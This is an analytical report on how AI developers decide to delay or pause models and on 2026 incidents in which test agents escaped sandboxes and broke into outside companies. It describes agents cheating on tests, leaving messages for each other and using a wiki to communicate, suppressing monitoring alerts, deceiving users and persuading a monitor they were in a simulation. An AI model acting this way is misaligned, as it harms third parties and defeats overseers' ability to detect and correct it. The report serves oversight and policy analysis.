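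OpenAI's plan also leaves the hardest decisions for later. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it an elaborate way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since OpenAI published figures that help its competitors and asked for rules that would bind it too. But Pachocki names only a range in which he expects surprises and leaves developers to agree on the actual limit. They may find this difficult, because Anthropic prefers to evaluate capabilities, and Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, although he now supports laws that would slow AI development.

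A shared limit would make stopping less of a competitive disadvantage, because competitors would have to stop too. Developers would still be tempted to choose convenient measurements. If the limit applied only to perplexity, a developer just short of it could put its computing power into later training instead, and its models could keep becoming more dangerous while their perplexity hardly changed.

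## Sign-off and decisions to delay or pause

Even if developers agreed on shared limits, people inside each company would still have to stop work when the company reached one. The same people decide whether to change the company's plans in response to a warning in an audit, a system card or a Risk Report.

### Who can stop a model

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, the group can recommend approving a deployment, running more tests or adding stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

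OpenAI's safety committee matters most when leadership wants to go ahead against advice. *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* (Peters, 2024) reported that the committee has the authority to delay launches over safety concerns, but there is no well-known case of it doing so. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, argues that safety and security decisions are the one narrow area where the company's nonprofit parent kept full control. The campaign wants the nonprofit to answer for what employees decided during the Hugging Face incident, including how soon they resumed training after a partial fix.

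Google DeepMind's internal bodies have a firmer role, at least on paper, than OpenAI's advisory group, which can only make recommendations. According to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a 2025 comparison of developers' policies, a body such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council must review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. But the policy names three possible councils, joined by "and/or", so an outsider can't tell in advance which of them must approve. The requirement also applies only after someone has found that a model reached the threshold.

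### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

Decision-makers also need someone to assemble the evidence. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, gave this job to a dedicated Preparedness team, which would run evaluations and synthesise reports (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July.

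OpenAI denied the Financial Times report about its Preparedness team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, first repeated the report without asking the company for comment, then added its reply the next day: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity separately. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

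The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a team, but it matters more whether anyone still combines the findings. Suppose a model is very good at hacking and also tends to deceive its users. A cybersecurity specialist might judge the safeguards adequate for an honest model, and an alignment specialist might judge the deception tolerable in a model that can't do much harm. Jain could catch the combined risk, but only if she put the two findings together herself or asked someone else to.

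The reporting line raises a separate concern. In July OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen, according to AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. Safety staff may now hear about training plans earlier, but they answer to an executive whose main job is research progress. Calcalist reports that OpenAI had already disbanded its AGI readiness and mission alignment teams, and that Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, had left.

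These are decent reasons to worry about independence, but none of them shows that OpenAI's evaluations got worse. Two months after the reorganisation, the company withheld a model because of its safety tests, so test results could still stop a release under the new structure.

### Safety documentation before training continues

OpenAI's September guidelines call for safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the documentation covers how training discourages bad behaviour, how sandboxes (isolated computing environments) contain the model, and how monitoring would catch anything that gets through. Someone from outside the group that wrote the documentation then prepares a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk.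 The training team has to respond to this report.

The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. Suppose a run has a serious flaw, and each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of noticing it and objecting. If one veto is enough, the chance of stopping the run is 78% (1 − 0.6³), compared with 35% if two of the three must object. But the single-veto rule also stops more safe runs. If each reviewer would wrongly block 5% of safe runs, a single veto would stop 14% of them, compared with under 1% for a majority vote.

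These figures assume that the reviewers judge independently, but they all read the same document and will tend to miss the same things. The dissent report is therefore probably the most valuable part of the process. It would be more valuable if its writer's career didn't depend on the people whose run it might delay.

Approval also has to lapse if the facts behind it change. OpenAI's guidelines require a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case. Training should stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The leader of a run is directly responsible for its safety case, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews.

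An incident on 20 September had already tested this idea. During a training run, a model that was meant to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." The company stopped that run and later paused the others.

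This is the clearest public example of safety documentation contributing to a decision to stop. Because staff had written the assumption down, its failure gave them an obvious reason to pause. But OpenAI might well have stopped anyway. The same safety case had also allowed the run to start with a gap in its safeguards.

OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them and expected to revise them, so they are more a plan than a record of what it has done. The senior leaders who hold the vetoes all work for OpenAI. OpenAI also calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes them harder to write for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the whole debate about safety cases for frontier AI as nascent.

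### Reviews before staff use and release

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises two later gates that OpenAI described in November. Before staff can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. If the model passes, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and examines the alerts from internal use, and outsiders test the most capable models.

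Using alerts from internal use is sensible because ordinary work exposes problems that tests miss. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI gave some staff a model trained to work on one problem for a long time. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in new ways that the existing tests hadn't covered, and the company paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole tasks instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. With only a single review before staff use, OpenAI would have approved the model without discovering these failures.

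Once a model has passed a gate, someone must still be able to stop it quickly. In August OpenAI gave staff 30 minutes to investigate a top-priority alert and expected them to pause the activity unless they could conclusively identify it as a false alarm. That makes pausing the default when staff are unsure, but it relies on tired people making a disruptive choice in the middle of the night. By November the system paused work automatically if a research model reached the internet, and staff could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

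### Delays and pauses on record

The table lists eight cases in which a developer held back a model or stopped work and gave safety as a reason. It leaves out Anthropic's ASL-3 activation because Claude Opus 4 launched with those safeguards already active. "Review" means checks before release, regardless of the model's capability rating.

| Case | Set off by | Length | Done meanwhile | What followed |
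|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Review | About three weeks | Extra safety tests, including on versions retrained to be harmful | Release on 5 August 2025 |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Review | About two months | Selected organisations used it to find and fix software flaws | A safer version in June |
| OpenAI's long-running model, reported 20 July 2026 | Incident | Not disclosed | New tests and monitoring | Limited access for staff |
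| OpenAI's research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, July 2026 | Incident | Varied by workload | Stronger isolation | Some resumed and others needed changes |
| OpenAI's Astra, from 7 August 2026 | Threshold | At least 11 days for some work | Tighter security, universal monitoring | Critical rating on 1 September, release by late September |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release, announced 18 August 2026 | Threshold and incident | Two weeks | Hardened research systems, wider monitoring | The largest planned run stayed on hold |
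| OpenAI's most capable models, 20 September 2026 | Incident | 11 days by OpenAI's dates | Fixed the network gap, tested the defences | Training without live internet access |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Review | Never released | Work on the failings | GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

Reviews set off three of the delays, incidents set off three, a threshold set off one, and a threshold and an incident together set off another. Outside pressure was not the main cause of any of them. Several of these labels are debatable. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was so good at hacking, which sounds like a threshold, although the company said that its Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required the restriction. Counting that case as a threshold instead of a review would make it two of each. Most of the sample also comes from one company in one summer. OpenAI accounts for seven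 of the eight cases, and several of those followed from the Hugging Face break-in. The cases show that both kinds of commitment can lead to a delay, but there are far too few to show which does so more often.

Individual cases are more informative, and the Astra slowdown is the best evidence that a capability threshold can constrain a developer. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities. The next day it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, many of these workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first.

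The threshold was not the only reason for the pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that earlier the same week, OpenAI staff had told a security conference that the company was already "consciously slowing down research to enhance security." The break-in at Hugging Face had prompted that work. The pause also covered only some of the work on Astra. But OpenAI did more than its framework required. It could have lifted a full halt once it had specified the necessary safeguards, but it kept work paused until the new controls were in place.

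The UK AI Security Institute found that even after the slowdown, the released version, GPT-6 Astra, made unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best argument for a review that looks at more than capability. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it after tests showed high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond the task without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. A capability threshold can't detect these problems, because an honest model and a deceptive one with the same hacking skills get the same rating. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale with a Critical rating, so that rating alone didn't rule out release. The rating may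 still have influenced the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, since deception is more worrying in a model that can break into well-defended systems.

OpenAI dates its late September pause from 20 September to 1 October, but on 20 September it stopped only the affected run. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the wider decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. If so, the wider pause lasted about six days. The network gap explains why OpenAI stopped the affected run, but pressure from lawmakers and experts, who were calling for a slowdown by then, may help explain why it stopped the rest. The White House wasn't demanding a pause, and President Trump said that the US would not be "putting on brakes."

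### Commercial motives and hidden delays

A company can cite safety when it has other reasons to delay a release. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's open-weight model, saying that its researchers had done something unexpected and impressive. On 11 July he postponed it again, this time for more safety tests. The same day, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released a strong open-weight model, which gave OpenAI a reason to keep improving its own. The safety explanation was still plausible, because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

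A commercial motive is less likely for GPT-6.1 Astra. The news came out the day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expects some people to dismiss the announcement as hype, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. OpenAI limited its loss by keeping the underlying model for later versions. Jackson gives the company credit but thinks governments should make such decisions, because competitors further behind have strong incentives to release a model in the same condition.

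Ongoing spending on safety may be better evidence of commitment than a single delay. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. A company might delay one launch for publicity, but it has little reason to keep paying for that much computing unless it expects the monitoring to catch something.

Outsiders also see only the delays that become public. OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only after The Wall Street Journal reported it. In November the company said it had held back "models, including" that one, but its summary of the policy didn't name the others. Suppose a developer delays ten models in a year after routine reviews and two after threshold findings. If it announces both threshold delays but only one routine delay, outsiders will see twice as many threshold delays as routine ones, when there were actually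 five times as many routine ones.

A developer that has not delayed a release may have prepared well or may have overridden its reviewers, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI could make these cases much easier to distinguish by publishing how often its Safety Advisory Group has recommended a delay and how often leadership has refused.

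## The 2026 incidents at AI developers

Several of the pauses in 2026 followed incidents in which AI models attacked real computer systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all reported such attacks that year. Where a developer has explained what went wrong, outsiders can compare the safeguards it promised with what its staff did.

### What happened

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. Agents running on those models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of the activity to the agents trying to cheat by finding solutions to the test.

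OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the omission by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI also missed some warnings. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and using the internet without permission. In early July, heavy activity by the agents caused an outage. Security staff made repairs and the tests resumed, but the leaders handling the outage didn't know that the agents were communicating.

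Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models, all in hacking tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. Each model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the test machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems ran. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it identified the target as real.

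In July Anthropic described these first three cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. By September it had changed its mind, and it now thinks the models tended to discount evidence that their targets were real and were reckless in pursuing their task.

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. In October Anthropic disclosed a smaller failure, in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a less capable model, had sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, but according to Fortune and The Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

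### Coding the incidents

The table codes each incident according to four rules:

- A threshold covers an incident if the developer had already published one for the ability involved, and the safeguard or halt attached to it applied at that stage of work.
- A procedure covers an incident if the developer already required a step meant to prevent or catch that kind of event. A step that the developer later wished it had required doesn't count.
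- Staff carried out the procedure only if they did it for the test or task in question, early enough to matter.
- The last column asks whether the step, done properly, would have stopped the harm from reaching outsiders. A "yes" or "probably" needs a specific reason.

| Incident and step | Did a threshold cover it? | Did a procedure cover it? | Did staff carry it out? | Would it have prevented the harm? |
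|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: monitoring the agents | Disputed | No, only other work | No | Probably |
| Hugging Face: acting on warning signs | Disputed | Yes | Only in part | Probably |
| Anthropic's four break-ins: keeping tests offline | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| False police tip: reviewing the model's activity afterwards | No | Yes | Too late | No |
| Meta's break-in | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |
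| Google's break-ins | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |

Meta and Google have no coding because confirming a break-in doesn't settle which checks applied to the test or whether staff ran them.

The "yes" for Anthropic is the best-supported entry. Its models could not have attacked outside companies from machines with no internet connection, and Anthropic believes that isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But isolation isn't a complete remedy, because some tests need the internet. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

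Both entries for OpenAI's procedures are less certain. OpenAI later ran its monitoring system on records of the incident and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had improved the system with hindsight, so the July version might have done worse. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody passed the May warning to the people who needed it, even though OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already included steps for detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents.

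Reviewing the model's activity afterwards could only have shortened the delay in the case of the police tip. No capability threshold would have helped either, because filling in a web form takes no dangerous ability. Anthropic's policy apparently had no threshold for hacking, since it didn't require the company to hold back Mythos Preview despite that model's hacking skills.

### A borderline case

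The hardest entry to code is whether OpenAI's Critical threshold covered the model that attacked Hugging Face. The High threshold clearly gave no protection, because its safeguards apply to deployment and the model was for internal use. A Critical rating, however, would have required a halt.

OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether the model had met the threshold. The argument that it had, as Fortune reported it in July, is that the model worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. The counterargument is that breaking into one company doesn't establish the breadth of ability that the threshold describes.

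Whether the threshold covered the model also depends on what triggers the commitment. If the model's actual ability is enough, the threshold may have covered it for weeks. If OpenAI must first make a finding about that ability, the threshold did not cover it, because OpenAI had made none. "Disputed" is therefore the fairest code, but the choice makes little difference to whether the threshold could have prevented the harm, because much of the evidence that the model might be Critical came from the break-in itself.

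### Why the break-ins happened during testing

To find out how dangerous a model is, a developer has to remove some of its safeguards and have it attempt difficult attacks, as OpenAI and Anthropic had both done. OpenAI later found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in the three cases it disclosed in July.

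The clearest advantage that the 2026 incidents show for procedural commitments is that they can protect people during testing, before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. A rule that every hacking test must run offline and under supervision applies from the start of the test, while a promise to add safeguards once tests show that a model is dangerous takes effect only afterward.

OpenAI's missing monitors show that a safety procedure can also depend on a mistaken judgment. Pachocki's explanation implies that OpenAI decided where to use monitoring partly by estimating how capable each model was. Its estimate was wrong, so the safeguard was missing, and staff were less likely to see evidence of the error.

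OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for training and tests in which a model uses tools, but only if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI underestimates a model's capabilities, that model could still run without monitoring. Amelia Glaese, who oversees OpenAI's safety teams, says in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see."

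There is a reasonable case for this approach, because OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. Suppose a developer runs 100 tests of equal size, and the model could break out in five of them. Staff flag four of those five, along with 16 harmless tests. Monitoring the 20 flagged tests uses as much computing as running four extra tests. Monitoring all 100 uses as much as running 20 extra tests, so the developer would need 16 more tests' worth of computing to cover one more dangerous test. That seems worthwhile if the test could end with a break-in at another company, but probably not if the model can barely write working code.

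Anthropic's failure was simpler, since nobody had checked that the machines were offline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had relied largely on this one layer of defence. The company generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only afterwards, too late to stop an attack. The four incidents took place in seven test runs. A random sample of 1% of transcripts would have had a 7% chance of including at least one of the seven (1 − 0.99⁷), and a sample of 10% would have had a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷).

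When partners test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, Anthropic now expects them to monitor the environment in real time and to confirm before every test that it is offline, unless the test needs the internet.

Anthropic's four incidents involved the same partner and the same type of mistake, so they are closer to one failure of procedure than to four. Developers found so many incidents in tests partly because they looked there. Even Anthropic's wider search in August concentrated on the company's own tests, training and agents, so it provides little evidence about what customers' agents do.

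### Would better evaluations have been enough?

Someone who prefers thresholds could reply that the evaluations were at fault, and that OpenAI would have turned the monitors on if it had measured the model correctly. OpenAI might also have avoided much of the trouble by designing a better test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one ((0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700)).

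OpenAI concludes that agents stuck on apparently impossible tasks tried increasingly risky strategies. On reviewing the records, it also found that attempts to cheat by probing the computer system had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. A good evaluation of the model's behaviour could have detected this before the hacking tests began.

Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, makes a similar criticism in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026). He says OpenAI relied on an assessment from the start of the test and should have reassessed the model whenever the task created a new risk or the model gained a new capability.

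Anthropic's experience gives this argument mixed support. After the incidents, the company built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The tendency was easy to measure once Anthropic knew what to look for, but its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Its tests had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Anthropic thinks its tests probably still have other gaps.

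Good evaluations would have helped in both companies' cases, but someone has to run them before the developer knows how dangerous the model is. Those first runs therefore need isolation and supervision too. The best suggestions for improving evaluations are also procedural. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable before running it, and the repeated reassessment Alabi suggests would amount to monitoring the model throughout the test.

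Monitoring can miss incidents. Anthropic tested several monitoring systems on its first three incidents. Its new live monitors caught this behaviour reliably, but a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's argument that the model was in a simulation.

### Developers that look harder find more

OpenAI and Anthropic have the most recorded incidents of this kind, but they have also published the most about them, so reporting bias affects any comparison. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems and disclosed it four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible, so the public would have heard about that attack even if OpenAI had published nothing. When Anthropic published its first report, it had reached two of the three organisations involved, and neither had noticed anything. Without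 Anthropic's search, those incidents might never have been discovered.

Anthropic began searching because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, so OpenAI's disclosure increased Anthropic's count of known incidents. The first search covered 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six of them, or about one in 23,500. A much wider later search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Comparing developers fairly would require the number of tests each ran, the share each searched and a common definition of an incident.

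The number of incidents attributed to a developer can depend heavily on how an incident is defined. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to state officials that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these cases may have been trivial, but counting them would make OpenAI look far worse than a competitor that recorded only break-ins.

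### Deadlines for disclosing incidents

In September OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents had used a German wiki to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks and said nothing. OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which gives companies five days to report serious security breaches and fifteen to report serious harm. The wiki incident didn't clearly fit either category.

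OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September. It sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment, and was published with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. The disclosures are voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, had told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws wouldn't cover these events and that lawmakers should expand those laws.

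In most of the 2026 cases, developers took longer to discover an incident than to disclose it:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer discovered it | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | From 11 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three | April or later | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | September |

A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would have changed little here. Anthropic published its first report six days after finding the three incidents, but the earliest had happened about three months before. A deadline would have mattered more for the wiki incident, if Reuters is right. To shorten the longer delays before incidents are discovered, developers would also have to promise to search their records at fixed intervals.

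### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and the company's safety practices. He accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. He wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

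The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals, which supports part of the complaint. But OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. The exact route was hard to foresee, but OpenAI could easily have foreseen the general danger of leaving skilled hacking agents unwatched.

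Pachocki's explanation is a weak defence because courts usually ask what a careful company would have expected, and underestimating a model can itself be careless. The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says that its own security alert led to the discovery and that it then notified Hugging Face.

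OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google partly support this reply, but they don't show that OpenAI took enough care, since the whole industry may have been careless. OpenAI's case differs from Anthropic's because OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment and worked together in large numbers, while Anthropic's models acted alone over a connection that people had left open.

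The suit could lead developers to publish less, because Bonta uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including an October report that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators full details of its incidents, so secrecy carries a legal risk too. A law requiring every developer to report the same kinds of incident would reduce the disadvantage of being more candid than competitors.

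Procedural promises will probably be easier to enforce in court than thresholds. OpenAI has said that its monitors weren't running on these tests, so a court would mainly have to decide whether the company had promised to run them. To find that the model had reached the Critical threshold, the court would have to settle a question on which experts still disagree.
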